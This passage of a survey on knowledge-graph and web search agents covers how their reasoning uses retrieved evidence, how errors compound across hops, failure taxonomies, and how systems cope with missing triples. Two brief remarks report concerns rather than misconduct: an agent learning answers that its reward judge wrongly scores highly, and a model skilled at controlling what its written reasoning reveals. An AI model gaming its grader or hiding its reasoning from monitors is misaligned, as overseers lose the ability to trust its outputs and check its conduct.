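| Agent | Correct answer | Query follows reasoning | Reasoning uses results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
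| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The agents are almost equally accurate but reason very differently. The version of Search-R1 with the format reward often received documents, wrote only that it still needed to find something out, and searched again. In one example, it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then immediately answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". The answer is right, but a reader can't tell whether it came from a document or from memory.

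Xu and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a small extra reward for reasoning that uses the search results. Averaged over seven question sets, the share of reasoning that used the results rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training instead of delaying it, the share reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the delayed reward raised the share only from 34.9% to 35.4%.

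The improvement may look larger than it is, because the same small model gave the rewards and scored the results. Xu and colleagues had trained this judge to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples. But an agent can learn to produce answers that a particular judge mistakenly scores highly, and that judge's scores would not reveal the problem.

Similar training should be possible for graph agents. It might be easier, since a program can check whether a cited triple was in the query results, whereas judging a passage of text takes another model. Canedo ran this check on single prompts and found that about 15% of cited triples did not match any triple in the prompt. Turtle gave the highest F1 of the seven formats but the lowest rate of valid citations, at 80%. Asking models to list their evidence before answering raised the rate of valid citations by about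 3 percentage points but lowered F1 by 0.021.

A model may recall the answer first and then write reasoning that matches the triples, so altering a triple and asking again is still the better test. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning shows. If a model can also solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, what it does write will show even less of how it reached the answer.

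## How errors arise and spread across search steps

A graph agent bases each query on the results of earlier ones, so a mistake at one step changes what it looks for next. In the Parasite example, the correct run makes three queries, which return Bong Joon-ho, Daegu and South Korea. An error can enter before the first query, at any hop, or when the agent reads the last result.

### One run with five different errors

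The runs below use a larger graph that also covers the 1982 film, the cast of the 2019 film, Bong's education and Daegu's twin cities.

| Error | Queries after the error | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | South Korea |
| Wrong film: the agent starts from the 1982 *Parasite* | Its director, Charles Band's birthplace, Los Angeles's country | United States |
| Wrong relation: it follows "educated at" from Bong | Yonsei University's country | South Korea |
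| Wrong branch: it continues from the actor Song Kang-ho | Song's birthplace, Gimhae's country | South Korea |
| Stopping early: it answers after the second hop | None | Daegu |
| Misreading the last result: it uses Daegu's twin city, Hiroshima | None | Japan |

If the agent starts from the wrong film, all three queries change, and it has to discard everything it has found to fix the error. Misreading the last result doesn't change any of the queries, so the agent only has to read that result again.

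In two of the runs, the agent leaves the correct path but still gives the right answer, so checking only the final answer would miss both errors. The wrong paths also lead to South Korea because most people who worked on a Korean film were born there, and Bong studied in the country where he was born.

The agent cannot tell from these results that it has gone wrong, because every query is valid and returns true triples. If it had matched "Parasite" to the organism, its query for a director would have returned an empty list, like those on the interface that Sun and Kazakov tested. That would at least have been a warning. But the 1982 film has a director, so the search continues.

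### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose an agent takes the right step with probability $p$ at each of $n$ hops, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. Its chance of following the whole path is $p^n$, so three hops at 90% each give

$$0.9^3 = 0.729,$$

or about 73%. If matching the film's name and reading the last result are also right 90% of the time, there are five steps and the figure falls to 59%. These are chances of following the correct path. The share of correct answers can be higher, because some wrong paths also lead to South Korea.

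*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of 50%, $H$ is about 6.6 steps when each step is 90% accurate and 69 steps when each is 99% accurate. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore allows a much longer search at the same success rate. The paper also reports that real models don't fit these assumptions, because their accuracy changes during a task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

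#### Adding repair

Let $d$ be the chance that the agent notices a wrong step, and $r$ the chance that its second choice is right. It may also abandon a correct step by mistake, with probability $f$, and not return to it. Its accuracy per hop becomes

$$p' = p(1-f) + (1-p)\,d\,r.$$

| Agent | Accuracy per hop | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 90% | 73% |
| Notices half its wrong steps, and 90% of second choices are right | 94.5% | 84% |
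| The same, but also abandons 5% of correct steps | 90% | 73% |

A false alarm rate of 5% cancels the whole gain from repair, because the agent takes nine correct steps for every wrong one, and each false alarm makes it abandon a correct step. Repair helps only if the agent can tell correct steps from wrong ones fairly well.

Backtracking also has to go back far enough to reach the error. The backtracking that Wang and Yu trained stops at the starting entity. An agent could use it to return from Song Kang-ho to the film and go on to Bong, but if the agent had wrongly started from the 1982 film, it couldn't switch to the 2019 one.

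#### When errors are not independent

Errors often cluster on hard questions. Suppose an agent never errs on 80% of questions and gets each hop right only half the time on the rest. Its average accuracy per hop is still 90%, but it completes three hops on

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5^3 = 82.5\%$$

of questions. Accuracy can also fall as a run gets longer and the input fills with earlier results. If the three hops have accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%, the agent completes only 61% of paths.

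*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently from step to step as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It reports that runs tend to either go well or derail completely.

Results from *Profile-Graph Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) also depart from the formula. The paper tests ProGraph, which stores an agent's memories as linked profiles, on 1,000 questions of one to five hops. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the one-hop score.

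| Hops | Questions | Correct | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 91.6% | – |
| 2 | 250 | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 81.0% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 180 | 76.1% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 120 | 71.7% | 64.5% |

ProGraph did worse than predicted on two-hop questions and better on all the longer ones. The two-hop dip also appeared when the model received the correct evidence, so retrieval didn't cause it. Only 9 of the 63 two-hop failures were refusals and the other 54 were wrong answers, although the paper suggests that small models treat short questions as simple lookups and are too quick to refuse.

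### Failures on graph questions

*Mindful-RAG* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024), an early study of where these systems fail, examined about 435 wrong answers that StructGPT gave to questions from WebQSP. StructGPT uses GPT-3.5 to pick relations and triples from a piece of Freebase. The researchers read a tenth of the cases by hand and used a language model to sort the rest into eight types. Five are reasoning failures, such as choosing the wrong relation or ignoring a condition in the question. The other three concern the graph's structure, the surrounding program and the scoring.

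Several of their examples resemble the Parasite errors. When asked for Justin Bieber's country of birth, the model stopped at the city. When asked for Niall Ferguson's wife, it chose the first spouse listed, a former wife. For the location of Sony Ericsson, it found the right relation but returned one of Freebase's unnamed nodes as the answer. In another case, the run stopped early because the program never responded to the model's request for more information.

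Some of the failures are faults in the test. Agrawal and colleagues criticize the model for looking up Andy Murray's birthplace when asked where he started playing tennis. But this is the WebQSP question with the faulty reference answer "2005", so no relation that leads to a place could have matched it. They also describe types of error without reporting how many errors belong to each, so the study doesn't show how common each type is.

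*Reward on Path* (2026) reports how failures divide between steps in a system that generates paths of relations and then has a language model answer from the triples they lead to. It counts any answer with an F1 below 1 as a failure, including an incomplete list. On WebQSP, the system failed to generate the reference path in 42.4% of failures, and generated it but gave a wrong or incomplete answer in the other 57.6%. On ComplexWebQuestions, the figures were 48.5% and 51.5%. The 95.4% that Sun and Kazakov traced to composing the search is much higher, probably largely because their agent had to build each path one query at a time.

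Wisam and Li (2026) provide the most recent evidence in *KGVoyager*. Their agent explores an unfamiliar graph and then writes a formal query. They tested it with four models, including GPT-6 Sol, on graphs about climate models, soil carbon, local services and computer science papers. Of 156 complete failures, 36% fell into a category where almost all cases involved the agent stopping early. Another 31% were reasoning errors, in which the agent chose the wrong class, property or entity, or joined parts of the query incorrectly.

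In one successful run, an agent recovered from a failed search. Asked how many papers an author had published at a certain conference, it searched for a property called "published" and found only properties for journals and books. It then inspected the conference's own node, found the property that links papers to it, and completed the query. Removing the tool for inspecting nodes lowered F1 on the soil-carbon graph by 8.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model, but by only 1.5 for GPT-6 Sol. The stronger model evidently had other ways to find most of what it needed.

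### Long searches of the web

Larger studies of how errors spread use agents that search the web. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by eight open models, including Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Annotators marked the decisive error in each run, the earliest decision that led to the failure, and assigned it one of six causes. The last column applies each cause to the Parasite question.

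| Cause | Share of failures | Parasite example |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandling candidates | 27.2% | Settling on the 1982 film without comparing the two |
| Evidence never found | 22.8% | Never looking up Bong's birthplace |
| Ignoring a condition | 19.1% | Accepting Song although the results list him as an actor |
| Relying on an unchecked source | 16.5% | Trusting a search snippet without opening the page |
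| Attaching a fact to the wrong entity or relation | 11.3% | Using the film's country of origin as Bong's country of birth |
| Unsupported answer with no clearer cause | 3.0% | Guessing |

In a quarter of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text. Liang and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble using evidence than finding it. Their selection of runs favors this conclusion somewhat, because they excluded runs in which the search engine never returned anything useful. Their figure of 22.8% may therefore understate how often missing evidence causes failure.

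In failed runs, agents made a mean of 16.7 further tool calls after the decisive error without repairing it, which was 45.4% of all tool calls in those runs. The agents that searched least never found the evidence in 29% to 33% of their failures, compared with 16% to 19% for those that searched most. The remaining failures of agents that searched more were more likely to involve mishandled candidates and ignored conditions.

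Liang and colleagues also tested repair on 213 failed runs by Kimi-K2.6. GPT-5.5 located the error in each run and wrote instructions for correcting it, and Kimi resumed from that point. This fixed 17.4% of the runs. Starting again from the original question fixed 9.4%, and resuming from the same point with only a general prompt to reconsider fixed 5.6%. A resumed run keeps the text that led to the mistake, so an agent without specific guidance may do better by starting over. GPT-5.5 had information that each run had failed, which an agent would not have in normal use.

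Assigning a single cause to each failed run is a simplification. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and found a second, independent fault in 26 of them. In one part of the data, a misread result took a median of 8.5 steps to cause a visible problem, compared with 5 for an invented fact. Only 10 runs involved a misread result, so the difference is uncertain.

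#### The commonest errors and the most damaging

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, divided 2,790 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into spans, each covering one small goal. Experts marked the spans that contained a harmful error. They found at least one such span in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones.

Gaps in evidence were the most common error, but runs with them failed less often than runs with some rarer errors, such as failing to check a condition, searching among the wrong candidates, or holding on to an early guess. A claim without evidence may still be true, but an agent searching among the wrong candidates can't find the right answer unless it widens the search. The study found only an association, and the rarer errors may occur more often on harder questions.

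In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from details about its players, and it settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final. The question gave a range of years in which the losing player had turned professional. The agent checked Zhao Xintong's year, which was in the range, and counted the condition as met, although Zhao had won the match. It then spent several steps researching the match's referee and never went back to consider another match.

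Wang and colleagues marked errors in 2.9% of retrieval spans, but in 60.5% of spans where the agent made a decision. Part of this gap comes from how they defined an error. They didn't count failed searches or tentative guesses, but they counted any later span that relied on a mistaken claim. A decision can therefore be marked as an error because of a false claim the agent accepted much earlier.

#### Hallucinations across a whole run

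*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looks for hallucinations in every plan and summary written by six research agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. It sorts the hallucinations into four types. Grok did not show its plans, so its results count only toward the grounding and noise figures.

| Type | Meaning | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
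| Propagation | A planned action builds on an earlier hallucinated claim | 0.2% to 1.8% of actions |
| Intent | An action departs from the question, or the agent overlooks one of its conditions | 0.4% to 3.9% of actions; 4% to 28% of conditions |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it | A score of 0.10 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Grounding | The agent invents a claim or cites a source that doesn't support it | 22% to 32% of claims |

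The 100 tasks were chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower. Propagation is rare when measured per action, but a single action based on a false claim can misdirect the rest of a search. The measure also leaves out false claims that repeat earlier ones.

Zhan and colleagues traced how errors spread by linking each false claim to earlier false claims that implied it. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the false claims linked to later ones came in the first third of the run. The researchers take this as evidence that early errors cascade. But more steps follow an early error, so a similar claim has more chances to appear later, and one claim can imply another without causing it.

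They also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in one agent on 20 tasks. The share of propagated errors that occurred late in the run barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%. They conclude that the pattern comes from how the agent works rather than from the model. However, these figures only describe when the errors occurred, so GPT-5 could still have made far fewer of them.

### Which findings should carry over to graphs

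Errors should spread in much the same way on a graph, because they spread when the agent treats its own earlier conclusions as settled. The snooker agent used a fact about the winner to meet a condition about the loser. A graph agent makes the same kind of mistake when it uses a film's country of origin as its director's country of birth. Both facts are true, so checking them one at a time wouldn't reveal the error. Graph agents will probably also mishandle candidates and ignore conditions for the same reason, and the wrong spouse in the StructGPT study is already an example from a graph.

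The proportions probably won't carry over from web search to graph search. A web agent can rely on a page it never opened, while a graph agent receives the triple itself, although the triple may be false. Web search nearly always returns something, but a graph query can return nothing if the agent uses the wrong relation name or the triple is missing from the graph. Agents may therefore fail to find evidence more often on graphs, and these failures may be easier to notice.

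Many graph agents can also take fewer steps after an error. KG-R1 stops after five turns and FoG after ten, so neither could make 16.7 further calls. KGVoyager averages about 20 steps per question, so it could make that many.

### Searching too much and too little

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured unnecessary and missing searches in two 7-billion-parameter text-search agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1. They counted a search as unnecessary (over-search) if the model could answer that step correctly from memory. For steps where the model did not search, they used its error rate as a measure of under-search.

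| Agent | Searches it could have skipped | Steps without a search that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63% |
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34% |

Both problems suggest that the models are poor at judging what they know. To test this, Wu and colleagues had four smaller versions of Search-R1 answer each question five times. They measured a model's confidence in its searches by the lowest probability it gave to any word or word fragment in its queries. The most confident attempts were more accurate than the least confident in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. This evidence is indirect, because a low probability can also mean that the model was unsure how to word the query.

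They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that required both a correct answer and confident queries. Compared with the same training without the confidence rule, the under-search rate fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, but the over-search rate fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%. Average exact match rose from 30.9% to 34.4%.

Searching can also make a model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They report that search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by a relative 24.0% (from 55.5% to 68.8%) and lowered correct abstention on the others by a relative 12.8% (from 54.7% to 47.7%). One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in abstention. The other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage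 points on average.

With o4-mini, accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, while abstention continued to get worse. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high had little effect on either. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6% and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, but the cost of each correct response nearly tripled.

A graph agent's search can still be useful when it repeats what the model already knows. If the model remembers that Bong was born in Daegu, Wu and colleagues would count a query for his birthplace as over-search. Without that query, however, the second hop would have no supporting triple, so training an agent to skip such queries would save time but reduce evidence coverage.

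## When the graph lacks the needed fact

Suppose someone deletes the triple (Bong Joon-ho, place of birth, Daegu) from the Parasite graph. The formal query that used to return South Korea now returns nothing, even though Bong was born in Daegu. It would also return nothing if the graph had never covered birthplaces, so an empty result shows only that the graph has no matching triple.

The closed-world assumption treats any missing fact as false, which is reasonable for an airline's list of tonight's flights. Freebase and Wikidata lack many true facts, so they need the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown.

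Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, give each claim one of four statuses relative to the evidence a system has retrieved. With Bong's birthplace deleted, they would apply like this:

| Status | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Daegu is in South Korea | A triple says so |
| Contradicted | Daegu is in Japan | A triple gives another country |
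| Unsupported | Bong was born in Daegu | No triple for or against |
| Unsupported | Bong was born in Osaka | No triple for or against |
| Out of schema | Bong draws his own storyboards | The graph has no relation for this |

The two unsupported claims have the same status, although one is true and the other is false.

### Four possible responses

A model that finds no birthplace for Bong can respond in four ways.

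| Response | What the model might write | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | South Korea, because Bong was born in Daegu | The memory may be wrong, and the reader has no triple to check |
| Infer from other triples | Probably South Korea, because Bong is a South Korean citizen | Some citizens were born abroad |
| Search another source | South Korea, according to an online biography | The page may be wrong or about someone else |
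| Abstain | The director is Bong Joon-ho, but the graph doesn't give his birthplace | The user gets no answer |

The second response relies on the graph also recording Bong's citizenship. The country-of-origin shortcut is the same kind of inference, but it uses a weaker rule. An inferred answer is more trustworthy when the rule holds more often and when the model labels the answer as an inference.

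### Why the graph alone cannot settle the matter

Li and Song prove that no strict rule based only on the observed graph can handle every unsupported claim correctly. The Parasite example is enough to show why. Imagine two worlds that differ in one fact. In world A, Bong was born in Daegu, and in world B, he was born in Osaka. The birthplace is missing from the graph in both, so a system sees the same evidence $R$ in each. A rule $D$ that decides whether to keep the claim $c$, "Bong was born in Daegu", must then make the same decision in both worlds:

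$$R_A = R_B \;\Rightarrow\; D(c, R_A) = D(c, R_B).$$

Keeping the claim means accepting a falsehood in world B, while rejecting it means discarding a truth in world A. So the rule can't both keep every true claim that is missing from the graph and reject every false one. A larger model or a better search algorithm wouldn't help, because the graph doesn't contain the information.

Graph-constrained reasoning, which lets a model write only paths that exist in the graph, would reject Daegu in both worlds. A system can avoid the result by using other information, such as a web page or the model's memory, or by abstaining.

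Li and Song also describe a softer approach, which makes a poorly supported run less likely without forbidding it. If the model gives run $\rho$ the probability $p(\rho)$, and $E(\rho)$ is a penalty for poor support, the new probability is

$$p_\lambda(\rho) \propto p(\rho)\,e^{-\lambda E(\rho)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Contradicted runs get a larger penalty than unsupported ones. With invented figures and $\lambda = 1$, the result might be:

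| What the run claims | Before | Penalty | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Daegu, which is in South Korea | 60% | 1 | 73% |
| Born in Osaka, which is in Japan | 20% | 1 | 24% |
| Born in Daegu, which is in Japan | 20% | 3 | 3% |

The probability of the contradicted run falls almost to zero, but Daegu remains three times as likely as Osaka. When two claims are equally unsupported, their relative likelihood depends on the model's memory.

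The penalty for a claim that the graph doesn't support should depend on how complete the graph is. If a graph gives the capital of nearly every country, a missing triple for a supposed capital is fairly good evidence against it. Few graphs cover the birthplaces of film directors that well, so a missing triple for a director's birthplace is weaker evidence.

### BRINK: deleting facts that a model could infer

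Early tests of incomplete graphs deleted triples at random. This can make a question impossible to answer from what remains, in which case a low score is little evidence about the system. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, BRINK, that avoids this problem by deleting only triples that other triples at least roughly imply.

1. A program looks for rules that often hold in the graph, such as "a child of your parent is your sibling".
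2. For up to 30 cases of each rule, it deletes the conclusion and keeps the premises.
3. GPT-4 writes a question that asks for the deleted fact.

The benchmark uses a synthetic graph of family relations, a subset of Freebase and a large part of Wikidata, with about 42,000 questions in all. In the main tests, random numbers replace entity names, so a model can't answer from memory.

The program measures how reliable a rule is by its confidence:

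$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{cases with the premises and the conclusion in the graph}}{\text{cases with the premises in the graph}}.$$

BRINK's threshold is only 0.3. A rule's true reliability can be higher, since some of the missing conclusions are true facts that the graph lacks. But several of the published examples are guesses. One rule infers that a child's father and uncle are brothers, but the uncle could equally be the mother's brother. Another infers that *Annie Hall* had a budget in US dollars because the film is American, the United States contains New York, and the graph gives New York's economic output in dollars.

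As a check, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the premises and the rule for each question. It found the deleted answer in 90% to 94% of cases, so it can evidently apply the rules when given them. This doesn't test whether the rules are sound, and a cautious model might be right to reject some of the inferences that earn credit on BRINK.

The table gives F1 scores on the Wikidata questions, this time with readable names. *Explore-over-Graph* reports its own figures and takes those for the other systems from Zhou and colleagues.

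| System | Complete graph | Incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|
| StructGPT | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Think-on-Graph | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Explore-over-Graph | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| RoG and GNN-RAG | 0.78 and 0.79 | 0.62 and 0.68 |

The first three systems, which prompt GPT-3.5 without further training, lost about half their score. RoG and GNN-RAG lost much less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on incomplete graphs helped these two generalize. However, the questions were split randomly into training and test sets, so both sets draw on the same rules, and the trained systems may simply have learned those rules.

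In about 70% of failures, the system never retrieved a path that supported the answer. In the other 30%, it retrieved such a path but still answered wrongly. For example, when asked for the actor Ian Holm's spouse, the system answered "Marriage". It had retrieved a triple linking him to Penelope Wilton by the relation "spouse", along with many triples about award nominees and their types of union.

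BRINK also shows that an ordinary score can hide the effect of missing facts. Generate-on-Graph (GoG) prompts a model to write missing triples from memory. On the family graph, deleting facts lowered the share of questions for which GoG gave at least one correct answer only from 60% to 58%. But many of these questions have several answers, and the others were still directly in the graph. Among the questions that GoG got right, the share of responses that included the deleted answer fell from 96% to 28%.

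### MissDiag: which missing triples do the most damage

In *MissDiag* (August 2026), Wang and colleagues start from 1,050 questions in KGQAGen-10k and the small set of triples that comes with each. They remove about 30% of the triples in different ways and measure how F1 changes. One version removes triples that touch the question's entity but not the answer. Another first removes triples that touch the answer. The table shows 7 of the 13 systems.

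| System | F1 with all triples | Removed near the question | Removed at random | Removed near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM (a trained network) | 46.7 | +24.1 | −3.0 | −12.1 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | −3.9 | −7.0 | −11.4 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 79.9 | −2.7 | −6.8 | −11.6 |
| GoG | 81.7 | −2.3 | −12.1 | −19.8 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 81.2 | −1.6 | −5.4 | −13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 85.3 | −3.0 | −11.1 | −21.3 |
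| Qwen2.5-14B alone | 90.0 | −1.2 | −6.7 | −17.0 |

Removing triples near the answer hurt every system the most, lowering scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing triples near the question usually had little effect, and it helped five of the 13 systems. Wang and colleagues suggest that those triples can distract a system.

The loss may also be small because the answer still appears in the remaining triples. In the original Parasite graph, the triple near the question but not near the answer is (Parasite, directed by, Bong Joon-ho). Removing it breaks the three-hop path at its first step, but "South Korea" still appears in two of the remaining triples. A model could give the right answer without knowing who directed the film, and F1 would not show this. A small loss therefore doesn't mean the removed triples were unnecessary.

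When facts near the answer were missing, the four models that read the triples directly lost an average of 30.2 points on questions with several answers and 14.4 on questions with one. The average loss was 26.7 points when the question came with few triples and 7.4 when it came with many, probably because a larger set often contains another route to the answer.

The three agents in the table all use Qwen2.5-7B. When the same model read all the triples in one prompt, it scored 3.6 to 5.8 points higher than the agents, and Mistral-7B roughly matched them. In the earlier comparison, GPT-5-mini also did better with a pasted subgraph than with Think-on-Graph. In both tests, the model reading the prompt didn't have to find the right triples itself.

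### Robustness or memory

After triples near the answer were removed, Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 64.0, while Plan-on-Graph with the same model scored 68.3. The agent looks more robust. It may have found other evidence in the remaining triples, or the model may have answered from memory, as Think-on-Graph does when its search fails. MissDiag doesn't report scores without any triples, so it's unclear which happened. A large drop may even be the correct result for a system that is supposed to answer only from evidence, since it should stop giving an answer once the last triple that names it is gone.

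A score without the graph helps to separate them. *Explore-over-Graph* provides one for several models, including two from 2026. It deletes 40% of the triples on the path to each answer, along with any other relations between the same pairs of entities. The last column below is the share of the graph's benefit that survives the deletion:

$$\text{benefit kept} = \frac{S_{\text{depleted}} - S_{\text{no graph}}}{S_{\text{complete}} - S_{\text{no graph}}},$$

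where each $S$ is a Hits@1 score.

| Model and question set | Complete graph | 40% deleted | No graph | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 87.3% | 83.8% | 79.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5, ComplexWebQuestions | 80.5% | 75.9% | 74.0% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 89.2% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ComplexWebQuestions | 77.6% | 68.8% | 62.8% | 41% |

Although GPT-5.5 lost only 4.6 points on ComplexWebQuestions after the deletion, that was about 70% of the 6.5 points the graph had added. *Explore-over-Graph* argues that its gains don't come mainly from memorized facts, because the models score well below the full system when they have no graph. But with the depleted graph, GPT-5.5 scores only 1.9 points higher than it does with no graph.

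A model can also do worse with an incomplete graph than with no graph. When 40% of the needed triples were missing, Think-on-Graph scored 78.6% on WebQSP with either model, slightly below what each model scored on its own. Searching a broken path may lead an agent to a wrong entity when it would otherwise have remembered the right one.

Models also know many of the facts that researchers delete, which makes these tests easier than real gaps. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, tested GoG with Qwen2.5-7B on both kinds of gap. With 40% of the needed triples deleted, it answered 39.3% of ComplexWebQuestions and 64.0% of WebQSP correctly. On 200 questions rebuilt from those sets to need recent facts, some from 2025, it scored 13.5%. The newer questions may be harder in other ways, but part of the difference is probably that Qwen2.5, released in 2024, had never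 seen the facts.

### Inferring the fact from other triples

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), from the group that created BRINK, built *GR-Agent* for this kind of inference. It prompts GPT-4o-mini to list the sequences of relations that lead out from an entity, choose the useful ones and fill in their entities. The agent can start with short paths and extend the search if those aren't enough. Its instructions include a warning that the graph is incomplete and that the agent may have to use several indirect facts in place of a missing one.

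One question is which country the French department of Calvados is in, and the graph lacks the triple that gives the answer directly. GR-Agent found that France contains Calvados and answered "France". Other systems stopped at the city of Caen or the region of Lower Normandy, and one answered "Spain".

On the Freebase part of the benchmark, when the rule was symmetric (if A is B's spouse, B is A's), the deleted answer appeared in 63.6% of GR-Agent's correct responses and 50.0% of Plan-on-Graph's. When the rule was that one relation implies another between the same two entities, GR-Agent's figure was 43.5%. GR-Agent did better overall than the other untrained systems, but RoG recovered more of the deleted answers for most types of rule.

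Every question in this test has an answer that some rule supports, so the test can't measure how often the agent would infer something false when no answer follows. A plausible chain of reasoning can still be invalid. The paper's opening example is an inference that Brad Bieber is Justin Bieber's uncle because Brad has a son, Jaxon, who is Justin's brother, but those two facts would normally make Brad Justin's father.

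### Predicting missing triples with embeddings

*Explore-over-Graph* recovers missing facts by graph completion, which uses patterns in the existing triples to predict new ones. It trains a model called ComplEx, which represents every entity and relation as a list of complex numbers. The score of a possible triple $(h, r, t)$ is

$$\phi(h,r,t) = \mathrm{Re}\left(\sum_k h_k\, r_k\, \overline{t_k}\right),$$

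where $\mathrm{Re}$ takes the real part and the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. Training raises the scores of triples in the graph above those of other combinations. Because of the bar, swapping the two entities can change the score, so the model can learn that a film has a director but a director doesn't have a film as director.

To find Bong's missing birthplace, the system would first add "place of birth" to the options because people in the graph usually have that relation, even though Bong has no such triple. ComplEx would then rank possible birthplaces, a small language model would filter them, and a large one would choose from those left.

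The first step works well. On WebQSP with 80% of the needed triples deleted, a search limited to relations attached to the entity found the right one for 10.5% of questions. Adding the typical relations raised this to 77.0%. Ranking entities is much harder. The correct entity ranked second on average in the complete graph, 15th with 40% of the triples deleted and 51st with 80% deleted.

With GPT-3.5 and 40% of the triples deleted, turning off the entity predictions lowered accuracy on WebQSP from 77.6% to 62.0%. Accepting the top prediction instead of having the language model choose gave 69.8%. The language model clearly improves the choice, but it may do so partly from memory. If the list of birthplaces contains both Seoul and Daegu, a model trained on text about Bong can pick Daegu regardless of the evidence in the graph. The system is meant to recover facts from the graph instead of from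 the language model's memory, but a test with readable names can't fully separate the two.

With 80% of the triples removed, the system scored 72.3% on WebQSP, below the 76.0% reported for GPT-3.5 without a graph. That comparison is uncertain because other work reports only about 62% for GPT-3.5 without a graph on the same question set.

### Searching the web

A web search brings in new information, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Then Retrieve*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model called Graph-RFT to plan its sub-questions, search Freebase and look on the web for any missing facts. Training combined example runs with GRPO, using a reward that included a small penalty for finding the answer on the web when the graph was complete.

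If a graph query finds nothing, the tool returns a message that recommends switching to a web search. The model still has to judge for itself whether to switch when the graph returns something irrelevant.

The table gives Hits@1 with the complete graph and with 40% of the needed triples deleted.

| Question set | Complete graph | 40% deleted, no web search | 40% deleted, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
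| ComplexWebQuestions | 80.7% | 62.6% | 67.2% |
| WebQSP | 90.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| GrailQA | 84.6% | 69.1% | 73.3% |
| SimpleQuestions | 76.9% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

Web search recovered between about a quarter and two fifths of what the model had lost. The low figure for SimpleQuestions is surprising, because each of its questions needs only one fact. Some of the remaining errors may come from the scoring. Song and colleagues report that answers from web pages often differed from the reference answers in wording or content. A current web page will sometimes be right where an old copy of Freebase is out of date.

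Planning mattered more than web search on the multi-hop datasets. Without planning, accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions fell from 67.2% to 55.3%. If Graph-RFT reaches its step limit without finding an answer, it answers from memory, so some of its answers still have no source.

### Correct triples that no text supports

A system can also check each proposed triple against text before adding it. This is useful only if true triples tend to have supporting text and false ones don't. Kang and colleagues tested this by deleting triples, letting systems propose replacements, and searching 6,040 Wikipedia articles for a passage supporting each replacement.

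The search found no supporting passage for 76% to 96% of the correct triples, depending on the system and the question set. Many Freebase facts involve unnamed nodes or obscure entities, and a passage rarely mentions both ends of such a triple. Even when it does, it may be about something else. For example, the triple stating that English is spoken in Cyprus matched a passage about James II of Cyprus. The search required a single passage to support the whole triple and covered only one set of articles, so combining passages or searching more widely might find support for more triples.

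For the triples GoG proposed on ComplexWebQuestions, a first search found supporting passages for about 4% of the correct ones and about 4% of the incorrect ones, so finding a passage was almost no help in judging whether a triple was true.

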